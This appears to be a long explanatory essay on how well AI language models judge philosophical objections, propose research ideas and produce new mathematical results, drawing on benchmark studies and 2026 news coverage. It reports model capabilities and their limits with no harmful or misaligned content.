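The researchers also had four to six people rate the same 52 objections and then discuss their disagreements for seven or eight hours. Before the discussion, each rater differed from the group's eventual average by 0.08 to 0.13. Afterwards the differences were below 0.07, and only three large disagreements remained. In one case the raters largely agreed about how strong an objection was, though they held opposite views about whether its conclusion was true. This supports the idea that people can judge arguments without agreeing on the answer.

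Most of the disagreements among the raters came from different readings of the text, but some came from different intuitions. One objection was that a person born without legs is no freer to walk than a person whose government removed theirs at birth, so poverty can limit freedom even if nobody caused it. Cooper gave it 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. The raters know one another and share many interests, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that a different group might have produced different results.

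### Judging objections

The researchers compared models by checking whether each one ranked objections to the same argument in the same order as Cooper did. If she gave two objections 0.9 and 0.2, a model received a penalty of 0.7 for preferring the worse one and none for preferring the better one. The average penalty was 0.173 for random ratings and 0.080 for GPT-5, and several small models did no better than chance. Letting a model reason at length before answering made little difference, although it had greatly improved performance in mathematics. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this reasoning mainly on problems with checkable answers, and that the skill doesn't carry over to judging objections.

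The dataset has since grown to 560 arguments and 1,461 objections. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests into a score out of 100. According to Epoch AI, the objections part of the score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because the experts' ratings are inconsistent, the best possible critic would get only about 85.

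In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest combined score, 73.6 out of an estimated maximum of about 91. The best models were still well below the maximum at judging objections. But combined scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that the objections test would stop being useful for comparing the best models in about a year.

One of the other two tests shows that the models understand at least some of the philosophy. It consists of questions, mostly written by Oesterheld, about situations like Newcomb's problem. In that problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the open one. Philosophers disagree about what you should do, but many questions about such cases, such as what a particular theory recommends,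 have right answers.

Epoch AI reports that 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers. Another 130 ask about attitudes, such as whether to take only the closed box, and aren't scored. Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the 407 right, compared with 40% for guessing. So the best models can nearly always work out what follows from a theory of rational choice, but they are noticeably less reliable at judging whether an objection succeeds. Decision theory is unusually precise for philosophy, though, and questions about politics or the mind might have been harder for them.

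The remaining test checks whether a model's judgements are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't rate "A and B are both true" as more likely than "A is true". The best models scored well below the maximum on this test too.

### Writing objections

These scores measure how well models judge objections, not how well they write them. The experiments with word lists and software tests showed that these are different tasks. Cooper and colleagues have a method for testing writing, in which one model writes a new objection to an argument in the dataset and another rates it after seeing how the experts rated earlier objections to the same argument. They say the ratings are fairly accurate, but they have not yet added this test to the index.

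Models wrote about half of the 951 objections in the 2025 version, and theirs were disproportionately weak. The raters noticed that a model would sometimes make a good point, apparently by accident, and then show that it hadn't understood the point. Vague objections were also a problem, because an expert who already knows a good objection can easily read it into a paragraph that only hints at it.

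We can't use this dataset to estimate how often a model's objections are good, because the researchers deliberately included many model-written objections that their best model judges disagreed about or rated highly, sometimes wrongly. The ratings were also only partly blind, because raters could often tell which objections a model had written.

A second model may not be able to reliably filter out bad objections. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* tested a fairly small model, Qwen 3.6-27B, on objections that experts had scored at 0.1 or less. Before any training on expert ratings, the model gave the 58 model-written objections an average score of 0.72 and the 42 human-written ones 0.62. It scored 29% of the model-written objections at 0.9 or higher, compared with 10% of the human-written ones. The way the researchers chose the model-written objections probably explains part of this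 difference. Polished wording doesn't seem to explain all of it, because the model's scores hardly changed when the objections were reworded.

Larger models are better at judging objections. In the same project, Claude Opus 4.8's average penalty for ranking objections in the wrong order was about half of Qwen's. But an author who used a model like Qwen to filter another model's criticism would keep many objections that an expert would consider worthless.

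This evidence is much thinner than the evidence on proofs and papers. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate objections in their own subfields, whereas one person rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections here. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, a single rating can take more than half an hour, so a much larger study would be expensive. These studies give no figure for philosophy or ethics comparable to the share of wrong steps a model finds in mathematics, and they provide even less evidence about everyday arguments over policy.

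### What philosophers found in 2024

Ye, Moore and colleagues interviewed 21 professional philosophers from 14 American departments for *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024). Those with little experience of language models tried GPT-4 during the interview, on a topic of their choice. None thought models could reliably help with the demanding parts of their work, though some found them useful for teaching undergraduates or learning about a new topic.

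The philosophers called the models "boring", "bland" and "cowardly". When a philosopher pointed out a problem in an answer, the model would give a correction that sounded convincing but avoided the problem. The models also presented every side of a question without defending any. One philosopher complained that talking to a model is like conducting an interview, because it never says it is puzzled or asks how something could be true.

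By contrast, the philosophers valued colleagues who take an idea seriously, push it further and are willing to take intellectual risks. One said that a good counterexample is among the best gifts one philosopher can give another. Ye and colleagues concluded that a useful critic needs either a stable point of view from which to object or the initiative to raise questions nobody asked, and that the models of the time had neither.

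These were impressions of GPT-4 and similar models, some formed in less than an hour. Nobody counted how many of the models' objections were good. Still, general, noncommittal criticisms get the lowest marks on Cooper's rating scale.

### The dispute of August 2026

By 2026 some philosophers were openly using AI in their research. In August the philosopher Dan Kaufman criticised the practice in Leiter Reports' *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, which drew about fifty replies. He argued that philosophers have held credible opposing views on every major question for millennia, so the aim of philosophy can't be to accumulate truths by the fastest method. He thought philosophy was closer to literature, where it matters who is speaking. He also argued that a model lacks the feelings and perceptions that discussions of beauty or obligation presuppose. He considered it a mistake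 for philosophers to talk to Claude or ChatGPT when they have colleagues down the hall, because he saw philosophy as essentially a conversation between people.

David Wallace replied that philosophy looks as if it never settles anything because the questions it does settle move to other subjects. Whether matter consists of atoms, for example, was once a philosophical question. A. B. Jimenez-Cordero argued that even if philosophers never agree on a theory of mind, they learn which objections each theory faces and which versions fail. Much of this work involves trying one type of objection after another against a claim until one succeeds, and Jimenez-Cordero expects AI to excel at it because there are so many combinations to try.

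That is a good case for using models to raise stock objections. A philosopher with a new theory would benefit from knowing how it fares against 50 familiar objections, especially ones from areas they don't know well. But someone still has to work out whether each objection applies to the theory, and Opus 4 failed to do that with the argument about Aunt Dahlia. Another participant, a mathematician who works in AI, suspected that models are about as good at evaluating informal writing as they are at producing it. If so, they would be only slightly better at criticising philosophical arguments than at generating them.

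Some arguments against using AI in philosophy don't depend on how good its objections are. *Offloading to AI Means Not Doing Philosophy* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes how its author set out to defend a conclusion in a philosophy paper and stopped believing it after working through the argument in detail. A philosopher who has a model write the argument would miss that discovery. A commenter on Leiter Reports similarly pointed out that working something out may be valuable to the philosopher even if readers don't care how the text was produced.

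This worry applies much less to a model used as a critic, because the philosopher still writes the argument and has to answer the objections. They do lose practice at finding objections, which matters more or less partly depending on the kind of objection. A philosopher who gets a stock objection from a model has missed little more than a literature search. But finding what is wrong with line 2 requires understanding how the argument works, and a philosopher who is told the answer may never develop that understanding.

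## How original and how workable are the research ideas they propose?

A research idea is even harder to score than a philosophical objection, because nobody really knows how good it is until someone tries it. That can take months, so most studies rate ideas from a written proposal. Researchers at Stanford University used both methods on the same ideas and got very different results.

### Rating ideas on paper

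For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, to propose one project each. Every project had to be about prompting, or finding better ways to word requests to a language model. The researchers spent an average of 5.5 hours on their proposals.

For each human proposal, a system running Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one on the same topic. It looked up related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas per topic, removed near-duplicates, expanded the rest into proposals and ranked them in a tournament of paired comparisons. A model then rewrote all the human and AI proposals in the same style. In a small check, experts did no better than chance at telling the two apart.

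Seventy-nine researchers reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them. They gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 for the model's ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas.

The comparison was between the model's best ideas, chosen from a pool of thousands, and human ideas that generally weren't the writers' best. Of the 49 human writers, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea at about the top 43% of their own past ideas.

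Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the model generated on a topic were distinct. The team converted each idea into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and counted the idea as a duplicate if its embedding was too close to an earlier one. Distinct ideas became rarer as the model generated more, so continuing would mostly have produced repeats.

### Carrying the ideas out

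In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 other researchers carry out ideas from the first experiment. After each researcher chose some preferred topics, the team randomly assigned 19 of them a human idea and 24 a model idea, without saying which. The researchers could change details such as the test data but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours each on average and wrote a short paper, which four or five experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

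| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | Model ideas, on paper | Model ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 points for the model's ideas and by 0.63 for the human ones. The human ideas ended with higher scores on all four measures, but with only 43 ideas that lead could be due to chance. The evidence that the model's scores fell more is stronger, since the difference in decline was statistically significant on every measure.

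Some of the model's proposals were too ambitious to complete in three months. One, on getting models to adapt to different cultures, said that native speakers and cultural experts would judge the results, which a reviewer singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained about the lack of human judges. Six of the model's ideas, but none of the human ones, lost a human study in this way. Leaving those six out didn't change the conclusion. The drop seems to have happened mainly because reviewers of a proposal had to guess whether the method would work, while reviewers of the finished paper could see the results.

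The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain. The methods stayed the same, and an experiment can't change whether a method had appeared in earlier papers. Yet the model's ideas lost a full point for novelty while the human ideas lost nothing. Disappointing results may have made reviewers less generous about everything, or the detailed descriptions of the methods in the finished papers may have made it easier to see that the methods were familiar. In both cases, the novelty scores given to the proposals partly reflected how new and promising they sounded.

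Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the drop could be smaller for current models. It could also be larger in other fields, because prompting is a narrow subject in which ideas are unusually easy to try.

### Old methods under new names

Reviewers who don't know the earlier work can mistake an old idea for a new one. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, therefore asked 13 experts to assume that model-written research had copied something and to look for the source. Of the 50 documents the experts examined, 36 were proposals newly generated with the Stanford team's code, 4 were examples that the team had published, and 10 were papers by The AI Scientist, a program that writes whole research papers.

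Whenever an expert reported serious borrowing, Gupta and Pruthi asked the source paper's authors to confirm it. They confirmed it for 12 of the 50 documents, or 24%. In seven of these, the method matched an existing one step by step, and in the other five it combined large parts of two or three papers. Another six cases remained unconfirmed, some because the authors couldn't be reached. Counting them would raise the share to 36%. None of the documents credited their sources.

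One of the Stanford team's published examples was a method for measuring how uncertain a model is about its answers. It described a "resonance graph" where a 2023 paper had used a "weighted adjacency matrix", and its other steps also matched that paper's. The reviewers in the first Stanford experiment hadn't noticed the overlap, which makes it more plausible that unfamiliar wording raised some of the novelty scores.

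The experts considered only two of the 50 documents completely original, but people who are told to look for copying may see too much of it. In four cases, the source papers' authors lowered an expert's score by at least two points on the five-point scale. Gupta and Pruthi also didn't put any human proposals through the same search, and the experts might have been nearly as hard on proposals by doctoral students.

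Software was poor at finding the sources. In a separate test with deliberately copied proposals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 89% of them when given the original paper, but only 51% when it had to search for the original. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin caught none of the 36 it was tested on. As with the missing words in the word lists, recognising a match was much easier than finding one to check.

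### Joining two nearby things

A list of ideas can be narrow even if each idea is respectable. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) compared the types of idea that people and models tend to have. They started from 11,683 papers published in *Nature Communications* or at three AI conferences. With a model's help, they summarised each paper's central idea and identified four to eight earlier papers that had probably led to it. They then gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those earlier papers and asked each to propose an idea. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4-mini, and two each from the GPT-OSS, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 families.

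GPT-5.4-mini classified each idea by motivation and by method, using seven types for each. Its labels agreed closely with those of two of the researchers on a sample of 150 papers. A missing connection between separate lines of work motivated about 12% of the human ideas, compared with 47% to 64% of the models' ideas, depending on the model. Combining existing approaches was the main method in 5% of the human ideas and 23% to 39% of the models'.

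For example, suppose one paper predicts bus delays from the weather and another predicts them from traffic cameras. A model would typically propose a system that uses both. A researcher might instead notice that both papers assume drivers follow the planned route, and replace that assumption. When the team reduced each idea to one sentence, "integrate" was the main verb in 34% of the ideas from the two models they examined most closely and 2% of the human ones. "Replace" was the main verb in 1% of those models' ideas and 9% of the human ones.

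Letting the models reason for longer narrowed the range of their ideas. The share that set out to connect separate lines of work rose from 50% to 71% for Qwen3-8B and from 52% to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving these two models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts didn't make their ideas more like the human ones either. Ideas from a narrow range can still be specific. According to GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas were slightly more specific than the human ideas and contained less boilerplate.

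The study's design probably exaggerates the difference. Giving a model a handful of papers and asking it to find gaps across them encourages it to suggest combining them. Chen and colleagues got the same pattern with other wordings of the request, but the models still had only those papers to work from, while human authors also had failed experiments and conversations with colleagues. Every human idea in the study had survived testing and peer review, while the models' ideas were first attempts. Researchers' first ideas may combine existing work more often than their published ones do.

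### Do different models have the same ideas?

If one model's ideas are too alike, a researcher might ask several models. In Chen's study, ideas that Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash produced from the same papers were, on average, more similar to each other than to the human idea. The two models' ideas had an average similarity of 0.83, where 1 means that their embeddings point in the same direction. Their similarities to the human idea were 0.72 and 0.78.

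*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported similar figures for open-ended requests outside research. The average similarity between different models' answers was between 0.71 and 0.82, and some answers shared whole phrases. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) argues that an average near 0.8 is weak evidence that the ideas are the same. Two answers to the same prompt already have a similarity of about 0.7 when they express different ideas, because they share a subject and a style. But the paper also found that models from 2025 and 2026 were as similar by this measure as earlier ones.

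Comparing models with people avoids part of this problem, since human answers to a prompt also share its subject. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 models in 13 languages and found that their answers were more alike than human answers in every language, though it compared them with only about three human writers. The average similarity was 0.86 between answers from the same model and 0.75 between answers from different models, so switching models adds more variety than asking the same one again. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that better prompts could make individual ideas more novel, but all the models' ideas still stayed within a shared range and leaned strongly towards digital technology.

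### Can a model pick out the good ideas?

The Stanford team hoped that a model could find the few excellent ideas in a large pool. When their ranker compared pairs of finished conference submissions, it picked the accepted one 71% of the time. On the proposals, it agreed with the reviewers about which ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter 53.3% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The reviewers agreed with each other 56.1% of the time.

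These figures mainly show that nobody could rate the proposals reliably, including the experts whose ratings made the model's ideas look more novel. They don't show that people were better judges than the model. The five model judges' scores are all consistent with a sample of 60 ideas, in which 53.3% is 32 correct answers, only two more than expected from guessing.

Newer models have done little better on some tests of novelty. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) collected 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, another large AI conference, in 2022 and 2023, keeping only papers whose reviewers had roughly agreed about novelty. Seven models read each idea in the test set with abstracts of related work and graded its novelty from 1 to 5. The best, GPT-5, had an average F1 score of 17.2 out of 100 across the five grades. Picking grades at random would have scored about 18.5,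 given how common each grade was. GPT-5's grades were off by 0.93 on average, compared with 0.86 for giving every idea a 3.

None of the models identified any of the ideas that the reviewers had considered not novel at all. They gave much the same reasons as the reviewers and seldom invented facts, but they did poorly at turning those reasons into grades. The reviewers' grades covered significance as well as novelty, which may have made them harder to predict. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, traced much of the error to a tendency to call ideas moderately novel. They estimated a grade from the model's internal activity while it was reasoning, then gave that estimate to the model before it answered. This improved performance by 22.3%, which suggests that the model's internal activity contained information about novelty that its answers didn't reflect.

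In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) gave six GPT and Claude models an easier task, which was to choose the more novel of two ideas. One idea came from a highly rated ICLR paper whose originality the reviewers had praised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the other in a single attempt, without reading anything. A computer science professor compared 30 of these pairs without knowing the sources and found the human idea more novel every time. The team had chosen 25 of the 30 because Claude Opus 4.6 got them wrong, so they don't show how often that model fails.

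The models' verdicts depended heavily on the wording of the request. In one version, the team told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. When the team left this out, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 52.6 percentage points, and it changed its verdict on 56% of the pairs. At least one of its two verdicts on each of those pairs must be wrong, whichever idea is more novel.

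Some judges did much better when they rated ideas one at a time, and Opus 4.6 had an average F1 score of 89 in that setting. Searching the literature helped the judges little and could mislead them. In one case, a model first rated an idea combining two concepts as novel, as the reviewers had, but dismissed it after the search returned a separate paper on each concept.

These weaknesses matter because developers use model judges to show that their idea generators work. *Tree-of-Ideas* (2026), for example, reports high novelty for its system based on average scores from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. Five researchers also scored some of the ideas. When Sternlicht and colleagues had models compare ideas from two generators, changing only the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average.

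Judges can also prefer an idea just because it reads better. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, took 26 ideas that researchers had carried out and paired each with a rewritten version that nobody had tested. A judge shown only the text preferred the untested version in ten of the 26 pairs.

### Recombination, and one good idea from a long list

It may be unfair to criticise models for recombining old ideas, since people do it too. Li and Chen point out that all three of Boden's kinds of creativity build new ideas from existing ones, by combining them, exploring what they allow or transforming them. They also cite Swanson, who proposed in 1986 that scientists could find new hypotheses by connecting literatures that don't cite each other. By that standard, a preference for joining separate lines of work is not in itself a defect, and Chen and colleagues accept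 that a synthesis can be a real contribution.

This is a good answer to the claim that a recombination can't be original. It doesn't apply to the findings about borrowing, because a renamed method combines nothing new. The difference in variety also remains. Published human ideas also draw on earlier work, but more often by replacing a part, separating two things that others had confused, or explaining why something fails.

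A researcher needs only one good idea, so the average quality of the ideas, or even their variety, may not matter. If 2% of ideas are good, a list of 200 distinct ones has about a 98% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). The first Stanford experiment offers some support. One of the researchers chose the best of the model's proposals by hand, and only 17 of the 49 choices matched the ranker's. Reviewers gave the hand-picked ideas 5.34 overall, compared with 4.85 for the ranker's choices and 4.68 for the human ideas. A knowledgeable person could therefore find better ideas in the pool than the model could, at least as judged on paper, though nobody knows how many of them would have held up after 100 hours of work.

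Finding a good idea among many proposals can take enough time to cancel much of the benefit. Reviewers took 32 minutes per proposal, so reading 200 would take about 107 hours, roughly as long as carrying out one of them. The reviewers agreed so rarely that the choice might still be little better than a guess. As with the earlier filter for mass-produced ideas, the value of screening depends largely on how much work it takes to test an idea.

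Testing ideas is becoming easier in some fields. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that turns hundreds of model-generated ideas into code and runs the experiments in parallel. On one of its two problems, improving the first stage of a language model's training, the system ran over 90% of the ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. An idea that runs may still fail to improve anything, but the experiment shows whether it does, so nobody has to guess from the proposal. Few other sciences can test ideas this way, because their experiments need laboratories, patients or years of observation.

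## Have models produced new results in mathematics and science?

Lean can check a mathematical proof far more quickly than an experiment can test most scientific ideas, so in mathematics we can judge models by their results as well as their proposals. Since May 2026, models have answered many questions that had been open for decades. The models' originality is harder to judge, because the companies that run them often choose the problems and publish only the successes.

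### Problems chosen in advance

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten questions from their own research for the First Proof trial. They knew the answers but had never made the questions public, and *First Proof* (2026) says they kept the answers encrypted for a short time. A model therefore couldn't have memorised the solutions, although the results weren't new to everyone. No language model came close to solving all ten in the week allowed, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

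For a second batch of ten problems in June, anonymous specialists marked the answers of four AI systems, Nature reported. The best system got six or seven basically right, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. Together, the four systems correctly solved seven, according to Digital Watch's *New benchmark tests AI on unpublished mathematics problems*, so the other three seem to have added little to the best one's results.

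In September, Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 unsolved mathematics problems. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website about Paul Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 still open in August. He picked those that seemed hardest and most interesting, and required that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Three of the 68 concern the number of colours needed to paint the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. Mathematicians know the answer is 5, 6 or 7, and each of those values is a separate conjecture for a model to prove or disprove.

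*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 mathematics problems. Each system had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It had no internet access but could use a library of 476,000 older mathematics papers. It had to submit a complete Lean proof, and a separate program checked that the proof settled exactly the statement Epoch supplied. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%).

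By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page that tracks the results, listed 17 of the 68 as solved. Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI. The 17 can't be compared directly with Astra's two, since they had no common budget and the page includes any solution, whether or not AI was involved. But Bloom had fixed the list of problems beforehand, so nobody could have inflated the total by choosing easy ones afterwards.

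The dates also rule out the possibility that the models found existing solutions in the literature, as GPT-5 had in an earlier case. Epoch's 68 problems had no known solutions in August 2026, and the models it has tested have published training cutoffs no later than June. In the earlier case, in October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but it had found solutions that were already published.

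### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families, each of which may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. If each family answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9% of the problems. The true success rate could be higher, because OpenAI left out results it thought unimportant, or lower, because some of the proofs are wrong.

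OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), and has since corrected others whose errors invalidated their conclusions. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs at the end of November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He is more worried about the majority that lack a Lean proof, and thinks that some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

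Experts have trouble finding those errors because some of the manuscripts are nearly unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems. The same writer asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and it called at least one of the prominent results "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence against the result, because model critics often reject sound work, as the experiments with proofs showed, and this one gave its verdict without an expert audit.

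Even a Lean proof can leave doubts about the accompanying paper. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two didn't match, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A mathematician who reads the paper to understand the Lean proof could therefore be studying a different argument.

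We also don't know who chose all the questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts expected, that they suspected the model had posed them itself. That would be important evidence of originality, but OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about it and hasn't published the prompts. It also hasn't listed the thousands of problems on which the model failed, though Sutherland thinks it should. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating this claim as unverified until other people can use the model.

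### Why a generator that usually fails can still find new things

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of proving a conjecture on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. In 3,000 attempts, it has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) and will produce three correct proofs on average. A mathematician checking one proof a day would need more than eight years to check them all, but the proof checker Lean can reject the failures without anyone reading them.

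Lean helps even more when it can confirm parts of a proof. Suppose a proof needs 20 lemmas, or intermediate results, and a model proves each one 10% of the time. The model would get the whole proof right in a single attempt only once in 10²⁰ tries. If Lean checks each lemma separately, the model can keep the lemmas it has proved and retry the rest, which takes ten attempts per lemma on average, or 200 in total. This is how the same models can make discoveries even though their proposals are weak on average, as the studies of research ideas found.

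The 200 attempts are enough only if the model starts with a list of the 20 lemmas it needs. Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but not that it helps prove the conjecture, so the model or a person has to judge that. If the proof depends on an idea that the model never proposes, it will fail however many attempts it makes.

### Two results about prime numbers

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann connected the primes to the zeros of the zeta function, which are the complex numbers at which the function equals 0. Mathematicians have good formulas for estimating the number of primes up to x. If no zero has a real part above θ, the error in the best estimates grows roughly like x to the power θ. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from a well-understood set that barely affects the error. If it is true, the error would be about as small as it could be.

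OpenAI's October release included a proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Previously, nobody had been able to rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. For x = 10²⁴, the new limit on the error in estimating the number of primes up to x is roughly 10²¹, compared with 10¹² under the full Riemann hypothesis.

The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that many ideas in this proof are familiar. People had toyed with much of it, he says, but hadn't put the pieces together, perhaps for lack of courage or foresight. So the model apparently combined existing work, as Chen and colleagues found models doing with research ideas, but this combination solved a problem that experts had failed to solve. Choosing the problem took no originality, since every number theorist knows it.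 The role of selection is harder to assess because, although the result came from a batch of about 4,000 problems, it was one of the exceptions to the standard procedure, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and OpenAI hasn't published the computing time or prompts for individual problems.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two programs confirmed that its theorem was identical to the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics. Experts had already vetted that statement. Several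 proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. The certification also establishes that OpenAI's weaker result is true, even if OpenAI's own proof is flawed.

Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement about functions instead of whole numbers. It depends on repeated zeros. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a zero repeated m times at each of N points, N is at most d/m. More repeats give a tighter limit on the number of points. Repeats are found by taking derivatives. For example, (x − 1)³ has a triple zero at 1 because the polynomial and its first two derivatives all equal 0 there. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method doesn't carry over directly.

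Alpöge says he had found a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas worked together, and that he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. The proof uses a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, instead of repeated zeros. Claude suggested that for a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain should have about √X links, or about 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and said there were dozens of similar moments.

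This is the best evidence so far that a model can supply a deep mathematical idea, but it comes mainly from one employee of the company that makes the model. He warned that he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out and that his description "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Keating's first impression was that the proof used something "completely different" from the familiar ideas in OpenAI's result.

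Alpöge had wanted to prove the hypothesis since he was a student, and had spent years learning the tools he might need. So he chose the problem and set much of the initial direction. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out that he hasn't disclosed his prompts or computing budget, so we don't know how many approaches failed before this one worked.

### Results that no program can certify

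Lean reports a failed proof straight away. In most other research, a model can write code that runs without errors and still draw the wrong conclusion from its experiments, and no program will report the mistake.

Establishing who deserves credit for an idea can be even harder. Suppose biologists share unpublished findings with a model, and its developer later announces that the model helped discover an enzyme. A laboratory can test whether the enzyme works, but the test won't show whether the important idea came from the model or the biologists.

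The mathematicians Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas for its solution. OpenAI denied it. A Lean certificate shows that a proof is valid, but it doesn't show where the ideas came from.

### Answering questions and choosing them

One reading of this evidence is that models now produce original results wherever those results can be reliably checked. Besides the results on primes, supporters of this reading can cite a problem from 1946, when Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, because the diagonals are too long. Erdős conjectured that, for many points, the maximum number of pairs grows only barely faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this conjecture in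 May 2026.

According to Quanta Magazine, the model used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and within days people had used related techniques to solve other important problems. Tao holds that the value of an idea depends partly on what others do with it. By that standard, this follow-up work is better evidence of originality than a correct answer alone. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats such results as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

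The other reading is that models are now very good at answering questions but still weaker at choosing them and at forming the concepts that make an answer understandable. Erdős and Riemann had already contributed much to these results by asking questions that turned out to matter. thezvi argues in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that getting a result often requires only asking the right question and letting a model work on it. After OpenAI announced ten results by Astra in August, people got two older models, Sol and Fable, to prove one of the results in ordinary chat windows. The older models evidently had the ability, but they also had an advantage over Astra, because the people using them knew that the problem was solvable.

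Failures are relevant here too, because choosing problems well includes judging which ones are within reach. Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged that the company had tried Astra on other major problems without success, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI hadn't said how many.

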